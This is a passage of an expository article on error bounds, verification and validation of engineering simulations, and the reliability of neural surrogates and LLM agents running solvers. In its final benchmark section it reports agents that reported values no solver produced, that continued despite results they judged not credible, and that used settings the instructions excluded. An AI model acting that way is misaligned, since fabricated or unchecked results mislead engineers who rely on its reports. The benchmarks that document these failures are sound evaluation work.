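with two starting values between −1 and 1. Interval arithmetic limits the next three values to magnitudes of 1.5, 2 and 2.75, and the limits keep growing. The actual largest magnitudes are 1.5, 1 and 0.25. Astrée avoids this false growth by describing the possible pairs of successive values with ellipses.

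NASA's PRECiSA calculates a bound on the rounding error and produces a proof that a separate program, the proof assistant PVS, can check, so an engineer doesn't have to trust PRECiSA itself. PRECiSA also covers cases where rounding makes a program take the wrong branch. The ten-element bar is such a case. Its peak stress is exactly equal to the limit of 0.45, so an error in the last digit could decide whether the program approves it. NASA researchers have used these bounds to rewrite programs so that they warn whenever rounding could change the branch.

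These methods suit control software, which repeats a fairly short sequence of operations. A finite element solver combines millions of numbers, and bounds tracked through every operation can become too wide to use. It is often easier to run the solver in ordinary arithmetic and then prove a bound on the error in its answer.

### Proving that an exact solution is nearby

Suppose the bar's material stiffens as it stretches, so that a relative stretch e produces a stress of e + e³. The stress at the top is still 0.5, and the stretch there satisfies

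F(e) = e + e³ − 0.5 = 0.

An ordinary calculation, or a guess, gives e = 0.42. A fixed-point test can prove that an exact solution lies close to it.

1. Calculate the residual: F(0.42) = −0.005912.
2. Choose a number A close to 1/F′(0.42), such as 0.65, and define T(e) = e − A·F(e). If T(e) = e, then F(e) = 0, so a fixed point of T is an exact solution.
3. Find how far T moves the approximate solution. The distance is 0.65 × 0.005912, or less than 0.00385.
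4. Use interval arithmetic to bound the slope of T over a surrounding interval. For e in [0.41, 0.43], the slope 1 − 0.65(1 + 3e²) is never larger in magnitude than 0.0223.
5. Combine the two. T sends every point of that interval to within 0.00385 + 0.0223 × 0.01, or 0.0041, of 0.42.

T therefore maps the interval into itself. Its slope is also below 1 in magnitude, so it brings points closer together, and Banach's fixed-point theorem guarantees exactly one fixed point in the interval. Repeating the last step with a smaller interval bounds the error by 0.00394. The true solution is 0.42385, so the actual error is 0.00385 and the effectivity index is 1.02.

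The test doesn't depend on how 0.42 was found, and A can be approximate. If either is too inaccurate, the test fails and proves nothing. For a system of equations, A becomes an approximate inverse matrix. The iterative refinement described earlier uses the same formula, but without the interval check that turns it into a proof.

The unknown in a differential equation is a function, which no finite list of numbers can describe completely. Mathematicians represent the approximate solution by finitely many numbers, check those with intervals and bound the rest by hand. They also have to prove that small residuals can only come from small errors, which is the role of A in the example. This is often the hardest part, and nobody knows how to do it with useful constants for a turbulent flow around an aeroplane. But the test can prove that a solution exists, whereas the energy bounds for the bar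 assume that one does.

### A flow that becomes singular without a force

In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a proof, based on this approach, that a three-dimensional Navier–Stokes flow can become singular without any outside force. Williams (*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, 2026) describes the result as stronger than OpenAI's from September, which needs a force. According to Faisal (*AI Helped Claim the 'Real' Navier-Stokes Proof*, 2026), the proof covers unbounded space and a periodic box. Alpöge and Buckmaster used Anthropic's Claude models throughout the work.

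A computer can't follow a flow to infinite speed on a fixed mesh. Mathematicians get around this by looking for a flow that repeats its own shape at ever smaller scales. With τ for the time left before the singularity, they write the velocity as

u(x, t) = τ^(−1/2) U(x/τ^(1/2), log τ).

If the profile U stays smooth and bounded, a computer can approximate it even though u becomes infinite. U doesn't change with time in a self-similar flow, and it is periodic in log τ in a discretely self-similar flow, the kind that Alpöge and Buckmaster used.

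Mathematicians had already used this strategy on the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity. They used an approximate self-similar flow to study a singularity from an earlier moment, according to Quanta Magazine (2022). Thomas Hou, who worked on that problem, told Communications of the ACM that rescaling makes the profile smooth and the problem "much easier". In a July 2026 talk, Buckmaster described using interval arithmetic to turn such numerical profiles into proofs (abstract posted on Mastodon by theHigherGeometer, 2026).

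For the unforced Navier–Stokes equations, Tao summarises the argument as a numerical approximation followed by rigorous perturbation theory, which converts it into an exact solution. This is the same idea as in the stiffening bar, with U in place of 0.42. The work has these parts:

- **The numerical profile.** This is the approximate solution itself, stored as a file of numbers.
- **The interval check.** It uses 128-bit arithmetic, which carries more than twice as many digits as double precision.
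- **The Lean proof.** It has about 600,000 lines and derives the singularity, but it takes the existence of a suitable numerical profile as an assumption.

The profile is a certificate, meaning data that allow someone else to check a result without repeating the search for it. The equilibrated stress in the bar is also a certificate, because anyone who has it can confirm that it balances the load and recalculate the bound.

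Faisal reported that, as of 21 November, Alpöge and Buckmaster had published the paper and the Lean files but not the profile or the interval check. They wrote in the paper that the profile "will be released soon" and gave its cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the file. Once the file is available, anyone can use the hash to check whether it is the one they used. But nobody can reconstruct the profile's numbers from the hash, so outside mathematicians could not yet confirm the result.

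The Lean proof establishes only what follows if a suitable profile exists, so others need the actual numbers. Omitting them would be like publishing the fixed-point theorem and the conclusion in the bar example without the value 0.42. A reader could confirm that the reasoning was valid but couldn't calculate the residual. To repeat the whole check, a mathematician needs the profile, the interval program and the exact list of inequalities that connects them to the Lean proof. Someone also needs to rerun the published Lean files, because Faisal reports that the package had not been rebuilt after a change on 20 November.

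In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Hansen (2026) argues that no algorithm can reliably translate every mathematical text into Lean without changing its meaning, and gives OpenAI's forced Navier–Stokes proof as an example of a mismatch between the two versions. When the versions differ, the Lean proof still establishes its own formal statement, but readers have to examine that statement and its assumptions, and can't treat a successful Lean check as verification of the accompanying paper.

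In principle, mathematicians could calculate their own profile instead of waiting for the file, since any profile that satisfies the inequalities would work. But finding a profile is much harder than checking one. Hou said that, for the Euler equations, smooth starting data chosen at random will "almost surely" not lead to a singularity.

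## Comparing the computation with experiments

Even an exact solution is wrong if its equations don't describe the real structure. Suppose the block under the rod has worked loose, so that the rod hangs from its upper end. The top then carries the whole weight, and the stress there is 1, twice the value in the model. McMillan (2021) warns that companies making safety-critical machines can follow all their written procedures and still leave relevant physics out of a model. A colourful picture of the stresses can then mislead people who lack the experience to question it.

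Engineers therefore need experiments, but they have to know the numerical error first. *Reproducible Validation and Replication Studies in Nanoscale Physics* (2020) quotes a principle of the engineering society ASME: "Verification must precede validation."

### Errors that cancel in the test

Suppose both blocks hold, but the upper one gives a little under load, like a spring three times as stiff as the rod. The model treats the upper block as rigid, so it underestimates how much of the weight the lower block takes.

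| | Pull at the top | Squeeze at the bottom |
|---|---|---|
| Real rod | 0.375 | 0.625 |
| Model, solved exactly | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Four elements | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Modelling error | +0.125 | −0.125 |
| Mesh error | −0.125 | −0.125 |
| Total error | 0 | −0.25 |

A strain gauge at the top would agree exactly with the four-element computation. An engineer who took this as confirmation of the model might then rely on it at the bottom, where the two errors add instead of cancelling. If the material can carry 0.45, the computed compressive stress of 0.375 is within the limit, but the real stress exceeds it by 39%. On a fine mesh, the computed stress at the top would be close to 0.5, and the engineer could tell from the disagreement with the gauge that something was wrong with the model.

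In *Verification and Validation*, Pereira, Grinstein and colleagues (2021) report simulations of flow past a cylinder in which they varied how much of the turbulence they computed directly. One intermediate setting predicted the length of the region of reversed flow behind the cylinder better than more detailed settings did. They attribute this to errors cancelling, because inexact inflow conditions made the region shorter while modelling and numerical errors made it longer.

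### The V&V 20 procedure

ASME's *Standard for Verification and Validation in Computational Fluid Dynamics and Heat Transfer* (2009), known as V&V 20, sets out how to estimate the model's error from such a comparison. Let S be the simulated value, D the measured value and T the true value, which nobody knows. The comparison error is

E = S − D.

The simulation's error, S − T, has three parts, and the measurement has an error δ_D = D − T. Subtracting one from the other removes T:

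E = δ_model + δ_num + δ_input − δ_D.

Here δ_num combines the mesh, iterative and rounding errors. Wrong loads, dimensions or material data cause δ_input, which was part of the modelling error in the earlier bar examples. The remaining error, δ_model, comes from the equations themselves.

The engineer knows E, but knows the other errors only through their standard uncertainties, which are estimates of their typical size. If the errors are independent, the validation uncertainty is

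u_val = √(u_num² + u_input² + u_D²).

The model error should lie between E − u_val and E + u_val. Freitas (2010), in *Effective Use of V&V20 Solution Verification Methodology*, adds that the degree of confidence in this interval is unspecified. If the errors are normally distributed, doubling u_val gives an interval with about 95% confidence. The interval is an estimate, not a guaranteed bound, and it depends on how well the three uncertainties are estimated.

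*On the Interpretation and Scope of the V&V 20 Standard* (Eça, Dowding and Roache, 2020) stresses that the standard's procedure estimates the model error and isn't a pass/fail test. Someone else has to decide how much error is acceptable.

### A worked case, with and without the numerical error

ASME's *Introduction to VVUQ* (2026) works through a ball launched at 50 metres per second. The model includes gravity and air resistance, and a computer follows the flight in small time steps. The computed range averages 86.61 metres, while ten test launches averaged 80.26, so E is 6.35 metres. The standard uncertainties are 2.78 metres for the numerical error, 5.89 for the inputs and 2.01 for the measurements. Therefore

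u_val = √(2.78² + 5.89² + 2.01²) = 6.82 metres.

The model error lies between about −0.5 and 13.2 metres, or between −7.3 and 20.0 metres if the uncertainty is doubled. Both intervals include zero, so other errors could account for the whole 6.35-metre difference, even though ASME calls it the model's bias.

The example then requires predictions to be accurate to within 7 metres. Adding E to u_val gives about 13 metres, so the model isn't accurate enough. ASME suggests measuring the drag coefficient better to bring the input uncertainty below 3 metres, and using smaller time steps to bring the numerical uncertainty below 1 metre. But if E stayed at 6.35 metres, the total at those limits would still be 10.1 metres.

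Now suppose the analyst used only one time step and doesn't know the numerical error. The other two uncertainties combine to 6.2 metres, so the model error is 6.35 − δ_num, plus or minus 6.2 metres.

| If the numerical error is | the model error is between | and the model |
|---|---|---|
| +15 m | −14.9 and −2.4 m | predicts too short a range |
| +6 m | −5.9 and 6.6 m | may be right |
| −15 m | 15.1 and 27.6 m | predicts too long a range |

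All three rows are consistent with the same computed and measured ranges, so we can't conclude anything about the model. Even perfect agreement wouldn't show that the model is right, because with E = 0 and a numerical error of 15 metres, the model would still be wrong by about 15 metres in the opposite direction.

Published calculations of the drag coefficient for the cylinder flow range from 0.6 to 1.8, while the measured value is 0.98. Pereira and colleagues applied V&V 20 to three settings of their turbulence model, with all figures given as percentages of the measured drag.

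| Share of turbulent energy left to the model | E | Validation uncertainty | Model error between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | +27.1 | 1.5 | +25.6 and +28.6 |
| 50% | +5.7 | 32.2 | −26.5 and +37.9 |
| 25% | −5.4 | 3.9 | −9.3 and −1.5 |

The computed drag differs from the measured drag by almost the same amount for the last two settings. This is good evidence that the model error is small for the 25% setting, but weak evidence for the 50% setting, because that result depends so strongly on the mesh. Even the 25% setting gave an uninformative result for the fluctuating sideways force, which came within 1.1% of the measurement but had a validation uncertainty of 56%.

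### The FDA's nozzle study

Fast flow through a medical device can cause haemolysis, the rupture of red blood cells. Stewart, Hariharan and colleagues explain in *Results of FDA's First Interlaboratory Computational Study of a Nozzle* that the FDA wanted to assess whether flow simulations could demonstrate a device's safety. The agency chose a simple test object, a 12-millimetre pipe that narrows through a cone to a 4-millimetre throat and then abruptly widens again.

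Twenty-eight groups computed the flow through the nozzle at five flow rates, corresponding to Reynolds numbers from 500 to 6,500 in the throat. The Reynolds number is the ratio of inertial to viscous forces in a fluid. The flow was laminar, or smooth, at 500, in transition at 2,000, and turbulent from 3,500. Three laboratories measured the velocities in transparent copies of the nozzle by photographing small particles in the fluid.

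The simulations differed considerably from one another and from the measurements. According to Malinauskas (2017), most groups computed the velocity along the centre of the inlet and throat reasonably well. The large discrepancies came after the sudden widening, where a jet enters the wider pipe and fluid flows backwards around it. They were largest at Reynolds numbers of 2,000 and 3,500.

The laboratories' measurements agreed to within 10% at every flow rate except the transitional one, where the jet was very sensitive to small differences in the incoming flow. Disagreement with the measurements at that flow rate was therefore weaker evidence against a simulation.

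Much of the spread came from the choice of turbulence model. Some groups used a turbulence model where the real flow was still laminar, which made the computed velocity at the centre too low. No turbulence model accurately predicted the backward flow after the widening. Some participants also made elementary mistakes.

In *Use of the FDA nozzle model to illustrate validation techniques*, Hariharan, D'Souza and colleagues (2017) isolated the effect of the turbulence model by running three that the groups had used, each at a Reynolds number of 6,500. The computed velocities along the centre were within about 11%, 12% and 39% of the measurements, and the errors in peak shear stress were about 17%, 34% and 80%. In their main calculations, the mesh uncertainty was below 1% where the shear stress peaked, so a finer mesh would have done little to improve these results.

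In other runs, coarser meshes made the results look more accurate. In simulations with the flow solver Oasis at a Reynolds number of 3,500, meshes of 5 and 10 million elements gave a jet that broke up roughly where the laboratories had observed. On meshes of 17 and 28 million, it broke up further downstream. In a perfectly symmetrical nozzle with undisturbed inflow, the jet shouldn't break up at all. Numerical errors on the coarser meshes had probably acted like the small disturbances present in any real flow. Adding random disturbances of about 0.3% at the inlet of the 17-million-element mesh moved the break-up point closer to the measured one.

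The accuracy a simulation needs depends on the safety margin. At a Reynolds number of 3,500, Hariharan and colleagues computed a peak shear stress that differed from the measured one by about 33%. But both peaks were below 60 pascals, and damage to red blood cells starts above 100, so they accepted the model for that use. At 6,500 the difference was only about 20%, but the measured peak was around 110 pascals. They couldn't accept the model there, because it might have computed a stress below the threshold when the real one was above it.

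### Calibration

Calibration means adjusting uncertain numbers in a model until its results match measurements. It's often the only way to find a friction coefficient or the stiffness of a joint, but the adjustment can also compensate for unrelated errors.

Suppose an engineer measures a stress of 0.5 at the top of the uniform rod, computes 0.375 with four elements and raises the weight in the model by a third to make them agree. This adjustment compensates for the error of the four-element mesh. The displacement in the middle, which was exact before, is now a third too large. If a colleague repeats the calculation with eight elements, the peak stress comes out as 0.583, which is 17% too high.

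An analyst can't use the same data to calibrate a model and to test it independently. Malinauskas describes a group that used the nozzle measurements to tune the coefficients of several common turbulence models. The new coefficients may well be better, but confirming that requires other measurements.

### Outside the tested range

Even independent data support a model mainly near the conditions of the test. Suppose an engineer stretches samples of the bar's material by up to 20% of their length and measures the stress to within 5%. The table compares three possible laws for the stress in a sample stretched by a fraction e of its length.

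| Stretch e | Stress = e | Stress = e + e³ | Stress = e − e³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.100 | 0.101 | 0.099 |
| 0.2 | 0.200 | 0.208 | 0.192 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.625 | 0.375 |

For stretches up to 0.2, the laws differ from the straight line by at most 4%, so the experiment can't distinguish between them. At 0.5, they differ from it by 25% in opposite directions. More measurements of the same accuracy at small stretches would help only slowly, while one measurement at 0.5 would show which law is right.

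Researchers often predict blood damage with a formula whose constants they fit to experiments. Malinauskas cites a group that tried constants from other laboratories on its own blood pumps and couldn't reproduce the measured amounts of damage.

A model that predicts one quantity accurately can still be wrong about another. In the FDA's second study, of a blood pump, 57% of the computed pressures were within one standard deviation of the measured average. But of the 12 simulations whose flow Malinauskas compared in detail, only two correctly predicted the position and speed of the jet leaving the pump.

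V&V 20 therefore has a narrow scope. ASME's *VVUQ Standards Portfolio* (2026) describes it as a method for one variable at one validation point, and a newer companion standard combines several. In *Estimating Modeling Errors at an Application Point Using Regression*, Peltier, Ghia and colleagues point out that V&V 20 can't give the model error for an untested design. They propose fitting trends to the upper and lower limits of the model error at the tested points and extending them to the new design, with extra uncertainty for the fit. This is reasonable between tested points, but beyond them it assumes that the trend continues, which tests on the stretched samples could not have established.

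Physical reasoning can sometimes justify using a model outside the conditions it was tested in. Hariharan and colleagues argue that if a laminar model passed a test at a Reynolds number of 1,500, engineers could use it to predict haemolysis at any lower number, because shear stress falls as the flow slows and the safety margin grows. They don't extend this argument to blood clots, which depend on other features of the flow. At a Reynolds number of 3,500, their model misplaced the point where the flow rejoins the wall.

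### Models with nothing to verify against

Calibration usually adjusts a few numbers in an equation, but an analyst can also fit a model to measurements without starting from an equation. For example, the analyst could measure the peak stress in a hundred rods and fit a flexible curve, or a neural network, that predicts the stress from a rod's length and weight. Measuring another twenty rods would then validate the model in the ordinary sense, because the analyst can calculate S − D, the predicted stress minus the measured stress, for each one. A neural network's error on data held out from training is evidence of this kind.

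Verification, however, needs equations with an exact solution, and the fitted curve has no such equations. An analyst can check that the program evaluates the curve correctly and can bound the rounding error, but has no exact stress to compare the result with. The analyst also can't refine a mesh or use a manufactured solution, which Freitas notes works only for programs that solve partial differential equations. For a rod unlike the measured ones, the analyst has neither a measurement nor a residual from which to judge the error.

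If the same network is meant to approximate the solution of −u″ = 1, however, the exact solution is defined even if nobody can write it down, and the network's output has a residual.

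## Why a learned model's number comes without an error bound

A neural network is a long formula with adjustable numbers, called weights. It is built in layers, and each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds constants and applies a simple nonlinear function such as max(0, t). Training changes the weights step by step to reduce a loss, a single number that measures how badly the network does on chosen examples or at chosen points. The trained network gives an answer for any input, usually within a fraction of a second, but the answer doesn't show how far it is from the exact solution.

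### What goes in and what comes out

Engineers put several kinds of network in the place of a solver. For the bar, they would work as follows.

| | Input | Output | What training reduces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate for one quantity | a few parameters, such as weight and stiffness | the peak stress | the difference from stored simulations |
| Neural operator | the load along the whole bar | the displacement along the whole bar | the difference from stored simulations |
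| Physics-informed neural network (PINN) | a depth x | the displacement at x | the residual at chosen points |

To train the surrogate, an engineer simulates a few hundred different bars and stores the results. The network learns to reproduce them, including their mesh error. If the simulations used four elements, a perfectly trained surrogate gives a peak stress of 0.375 for the uniform bar. A test against other four-element simulations would show no error.

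A neural operator learns a rule that turns one function into another. For the bar, the exact rule is

u(x) = ∫₀¹ G(x, y) f(y) dy,

where G(x, y) is x(1 − y) if x is less than y, and y(1 − x) otherwise. It gives the displacement at x due to a unit force at y. One simple kind of neural operator puts a network in place of G. If that network were off by at most 0.001 everywhere, the displacement would be off by at most 0.001 for any load no greater than 1. But the stored simulations test the learned rule only on the loads they contain.

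A PINN needs no stored simulations, and the engineer trains it for one particular bar. With v for the network's output and x₁, …, x_N for the chosen points (called collocation points), a typical loss is

(1/N) Σ (1 + v″(xⱼ))² + v(0)² + v(1)².

The program can differentiate the network's formula exactly, so it calculates the residual 1 + v″ without a mesh.

### A good network exists, but training may not find it

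Approximation theorems show that a network with enough weights can represent any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as desired, much as a fine enough mesh can fit the displacement of the bar. For the finite element method, Céa's lemma also guarantees that the computed solution is nearly the best one on the mesh, and the program finds it by solving a linear system. A larger network can represent better approximations too, but no comparable result guarantees that training finds them.

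Training can fail even with a tiny network. Suppose the network's output is a·max(0, wx + b), and training starts from w = −1 and b = −1. Then wx + b is negative along the whole bar, so the output is zero. Small changes to the weights leave it at zero, so the training program finds no direction that reduces the loss, and stops. Other weights would give a much better fit. Engineers use many more weights and restart from different random values, which makes such failures less likely. But these measures don't show how close the final network is to the best one.

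Haugen, Stepanenko and Hansen (2025), in *Trustworthy AI in Numerics*, cite a more fundamental obstacle. Suppose an algorithm must find a minimiser, a point where a function is smallest, and its input is available to any chosen accuracy but not exactly. For certain classes of basic problems, including linear programming, there is a threshold ε₁ > 0. If ε is greater than ε₁, an algorithm can efficiently find a point within ε of a minimiser. If ε is less than ε₁, no algorithm can do this for every input in the class, and neither can a randomised algorithm with probability above 1/2. Every number between 0 and 1 is the threshold for some class of problems.

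The linear program of minimising δx over x between 0 and 1 shows how this happens. The minimiser is 0 if δ is positive and 1 if it's negative, and any x will do if δ is zero. The answer x = 1/2 is always within 1/2 of a minimiser, but no algorithm can guarantee a closer answer. If δ is zero, the algorithm has to stop after reading finitely many zero digits. A tiny positive δ and a tiny negative δ could start with the same digits, so the algorithm would give the same answer for both, and no answer is closer than 1/2 to both 0 and 1. An algorithm that guesses at random can do no better than an even chance in both cases, so the threshold is 1/2.

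These examples are convex, but Haugen and colleagues state that the same thing happens in the harder, non-convex problem of training networks. They conclude that neither an existence theorem nor a theorem about the ideal minimiser guarantees the accuracy of the trained network. In general, that guarantee requires a bound computed after training.

The result doesn't show that any particular network is inaccurate. A class of problems can contain many easy inputs, and in the example a wrong x hardly changes δx, because δ is tiny. The finite element equations for the bar avoid the difficulty because they have exactly one solution, which changes only slightly when the load changes slightly.

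### A loss of zero and a stress twice too large

Suppose that training does succeed and brings the loss of a PINN for the bar down to exactly zero, with 17 collocation points at x = 0, 1/16, 2/16 and so on up to 1. Consider the function

v(x) = x(1 − x)/2 + 0.01 sin(16πx).

It is zero at both ends of the bar, and its residual is

1 + v″ = −0.01 (16π)² sin(16πx) = −25.3 sin(16πx).

The sine is zero at every multiple of 1/16, so v satisfies the equation exactly at all 17 points. Its loss is zero, the same as for the true solution. The stress is

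v′(x) = 1/2 − x + 0.503 cos(16πx),

which is wrong by up to 0.503, although the true peak is only 0.5. At the top of the bar, v gives a stress of 1.003. With −0.01 in place of 0.01, it gives −0.003, so the most heavily stretched part of the bar would seem to carry almost nothing. The factor 0.01 is arbitrary as well. With a factor of 1, the loss would still be zero and the stress would be wrong by 50, so a zero loss at these points puts no limit on the error.

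For comparison, the four-element solution has a residual of 1 throughout the bar, yet its peak stress is off by only 0.125. The finite element solution is a straight line between nodes, so it cannot oscillate there, whereas a network can take almost any shape between its collocation points.

An engineer would easily catch this v by calculating the residual at fresh points, since its size is 25.3 halfway between the old ones. Fresh points are less reliable for catching a narrow fault. Suppose the residual is 50 in the top hundredth of the bar and zero elsewhere. The network then leaves out nearly half the bar's weight, beside the upper support, and its stress at the top is 0.0025 instead of 0.5. A hundred random points have a 37% chance of all missing that stretch.

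More points don't solve the problem in general. In *Rigorous Error Certification for Neural PDE Solvers*, Mukherjee, Fitzsimmons and colleagues (2026) give a sequence of functions for an even simpler equation, f = 0. Each function is zero at n + 1 equally spaced points and rises to 1 between them, with steeper sides as n grows. The loss is always zero even though the largest error is always 1. They prove that a vanishing residual guarantees convergence if the approximations stay within a compact set. In some cases, a fixed limit on how steep the functions may be can ensure this by ruling out ever sharper oscillations, but a standard PINN loss contains no such limit.

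In practice, training often doesn't reach a low loss. *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) cites several studies in which PINNs failed to converge to a reasonable approximation, even on toy problems.

### Outside the training examples

A surrogate trained on simulations can have a small average error and still be badly wrong for one design. If it is exact on 999 of 1,000 test bars and off by 0.1 on the last, its root-mean-square error is only about 0.003. In *Towards instance-dependent approximation guarantees for scientific machine learning using Lipschitz neural networks*, Novello, Gauchy and colleagues trained a network on 5,000 simulations of heat spreading across a plate, with edge temperatures between 0 and 1. The largest error they found was 0.17, or 17% of the temperature range.

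Test bars usually come from the same range as the training bars. To see what can happen outside that range, consider the bar with stiffness μ in its lower half and 1 in its upper half. The exact stress at the top is (μ + 3)/(4(μ + 1)). Suppose an engineer calculates this stress for μ = 1, 1.5 and 2, and fits a quadratic through the three results as a stand-in for a trained network.

| μ | Exact stress at the top | Fitted curve |
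|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 0.472 | 0.473 |
| 1.75 | 0.432 | 0.431 |
| 0.1 | 0.705 | 0.632 |
| 10 | 0.295 | 2.15 |

For μ between 1 and 2, the curve is accurate to about 0.2%. At μ = 0.1 it is 10% too low, so if the material could carry a stress of up to 0.65, the engineer would approve an unsafe bar. At μ = 10 the curve gives about seven times the true stress. A network would extrapolate differently from a quadratic, but the training data don't determine how.

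The reduced basis surrogate for this bar came with an error bound that grew with the error and so gave a warning. The fitted curve can't provide such a bound, because it produces only a stress, not a displacement that can be put into the equation.

*SIMSHIFT* (Setinek, Galletti and colleagues, 2025) tested neural surrogates on four industrial tasks: hot rolling, sheet metal forming, electric motor design and heatsink design. It reports that accuracy often drops significantly on configurations outside the training range, such as new dimensions. The paper also tested methods that adapt a network to a new range without new simulations there, but still describes robustness as an open problem. *Test-time Generalization for Physics through Neural Operator Splitting* (2026) likewise reports that neural surrogates trained at scale can be very accurate on familiar inputs but often become much less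 accurate with unfamiliar parameters or forces.

Using a bigger network doesn't necessarily help. *Out-of-distribution generalization of deep-learning surrogates for 2D PDE-generated dynamics* (2026) compares networks trained on at most 100 simulations per equation and tests them on starting conditions unlike those in training. A fairly simple convolutional network matched or outperformed several more complex designs, including neural operators and transformers, and took much less time to train.

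### The case for speed

The main argument for learned models is their speed, but early papers exaggerated it. McGreivy and Hakim reviewed research on fluid flow and related equations and found 76 papers claiming that a learned model outperformed a standard numerical method. They judged that 60 of these (79%) used a weak baseline, 14 made a fair comparison, and two were in doubt.

McGreivy and Hakim set two conditions for a fair comparison. The two methods must have equal accuracy or equal running time, and the standard method must be an efficient one. The first condition matters because any solver becomes faster if the user accepts a larger error. Without it, they point out, one could conclude that a method is orders of magnitude faster than itself. For the bar, a network with a 10% error in the peak stress should be compared with a ten-element mesh, not with the thousand-element mesh that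 may have supplied its training data.

The review also repeated ten of the comparisons with a stronger baseline, and the standard method did better in seven. In the 14 papers with fair comparisons, the speed-ups given as a factor ranged from 2 to 5, while some of the other papers claimed factors of up to a million. The review left out PINNs because standard methods were already known to outperform them by orders of magnitude at solving an equation with given data. It covers work published before 2024, so it doesn't establish how fast current surrogates are, but it does show why a speed claim means little without a measurement of the error.

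There is a good case for using surrogates in early design. Suppose a designer wants to compare 100,000 bracket shapes but can run only 1,000 full simulations. The designer can train a surrogate on 900 of them, use it to rank all the shapes, and check the best candidates with the remaining 100. If the surrogate is wrong about a shape, the designer may waste a simulation or miss a good design, but the error won't get an unsafe bracket approved as long as the final checks are sound. Good average accuracy is therefore enough at this stage, and a guaranteed error bound would add little.

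Novello and colleagues, who work on guarantees for such models, say recent surrogates perform very well even without strict bounds. They also mention ways to use learning without weakening the guarantees of a standard solver, such as preconditioning, which makes the solver's equations easier to solve. In these methods, the network speeds up the solver, but the solver still determines the answer. Several of the 14 papers that McGreivy and Hakim considered fair did something similar.

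### Language models that state a number

A language model produces text piece by piece, using probabilities learned from other text. If someone asks it for the peak stress in the bar, it may reply "0.5". The reply contains no displacement or mesh, so an engineer can't calculate a residual or refine the mesh. If the model adds "accurate to within 2%", that claim isn't an error bound, because the model produces it the same way it produced the number.

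The model may also show its derivation. For the bar, this takes a few lines that anyone can check, so the engineer relies on the derivation, regardless of who or what wrote it. Most engineering problems have no solution that short, so the number has to come from a solver.

A language model can run a finite element program if it works as an agent, meaning that it can also write files, execute commands and read the results. If the agent sets up the program and reports 0.375, the number has the same mesh error as if a person had set it up. The engineer can test the code with a manufactured solution, solve the problem again on a finer mesh, and check whether the supports carry the whole weight. The files remain available, so these checks don't depend on the agent's description of its work.

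### How well agents do

In 2025, agents and models were still poor at this. *CFDLLMBench* (2025) reports that the best models had success rates of 14% on writing flow programs, 34% on basic tasks with OpenFOAM, a widely used open-source flow program, and 25% on advanced OpenFOAM tasks. In January 2026, *Towards LLM-enabled autonomous combustion research* (2026) reported 44% on the same advanced tasks. A month later, *A Preliminary Assessment of Coding Agents for CFD Workflows* (2026) found that results depended heavily on the model. On four cases that required a new mesh around an obstacle, MiniMax M2.1 consistently failed to create the mesh, while GPT-5.2 completed the simulations.

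*FEM-Bench* (Mohammadzadeh, Shor and colleagues, 2025) tests language models on 33 finite element programming tasks from a first graduate course. Gemini 3 Pro, the best at writing the code, solved 30 of them at least once in five attempts, but only 26 every time. The models also had to write tests that would pass a correct program and fail several known faulty ones. GPT-5 did best at this, with an average success rate of 73.8%. An engineer who lets a model test its own program can therefore expect some of the tests to miss faults.

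*OSWorld-Science* (September 2026) covers newer models and applies strict numerical checks. It includes 14 tasks in the commercial flow program Ansys Fluent, where most quantities had to be within 0.1% of a reference value. Another 14 tasks use OpenFOAM and require solutions on a coarse and a fine mesh. The grader restarts its own solver from the submitted solution to see whether the solution changes. It also checks that the quantities of interest converge between the meshes and agree with reference values.

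| Model | Fluent tasks passed | OpenFOAM tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 14 of 14 | 14 of 14 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 12 of 14 | 13 of 14 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 12 of 14 | 10 of 14 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 10 of 14 | 11 of 14 |
| Eight other models together | 18 of 112 | 29 of 112 |

The best agent can therefore carry out well-specified flow calculations very reliably. But the tasks supplied the meshes or prescribed the settings, so they hardly tested whether an agent can choose a suitable model for a real product. Each AI model also attempted each task only once, and when GPT-6 Astra repeated eight of the Fluent tasks, two results changed. Even if the 28 tasks were a random sample of engineering work, 28 successes would still be compatible with a failure rate of about 10%, at 95% confidence.

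In 20 of the failed OpenFOAM runs, the agent computed a solution with a setting that contradicted the instructions. Five of these runs diverged, which is easy to notice, but the other 15 converged to the solution of a different problem and so looked like successes. Kimi K3, for example, chose a variant of a numerical scheme that the instructions had explicitly excluded, and correcting one word made the run pass. Refining the mesh may not reveal such a mistake, just as it didn't reveal that the program had halved the bar's load.

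In a Fluent task on the flow around a cylinder, GPT-5.6 Terra and Kimi K3 both failed to select the cylinder's surface, and the program showed zero drag. Kimi K3 treated this as a sign of a mistake and corrected the selection. GPT-5.6 Terra described the value as not credible, but concluded that its setup was right and continued. It never reconciled the zero with the correct drag, which it had from another part of the program. In two other runs, Qwen-CUA reported values that no solver had produced.

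Two benchmarks from November 2026 measure how often a finished run gives a usable result. In *EasyFoam*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave their agent 100 demanding OpenFOAM tasks. It completed 72 and met the numerical requirements, such as stability and convergence, in 62. The quantity of interest was acceptable in only seven, and six tasks passed every check. On an easier set of 126 tasks, the agent completed 123 and passed every check in 52.

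Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does a completed simulation run mean a usable urban wind result*, scored an agent's files and records separately from its numbers. On 28 of 30 tasks, a plain agent earned at least as many points as perfect files and records alone could give, but an independent program could confirm some of its numbers from the raw output on only six. Qu and colleagues then added automatic checks that gave the agent a list of specific discrepancies before it could submit. With the same language model, the program could confirm some numbers on 17 tasks. The tests used small, inexpensive models from DeepSeek, so the scores are weak evidence of what the strongest models can do. The results still show that counting finished runs overstates how often an agent's answer is right, and that checks outside the language model help.

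Most of these tasks concern fluids, but there are also agents for structures. *What Do CAE Simulation Agents Really Need Beyond a Generic Harness?* (2026) describes MASSE, which divides the work among nine agents, from calculating the loads to the final safety assessment. An engineer using such a system may see only the last agent's summary.

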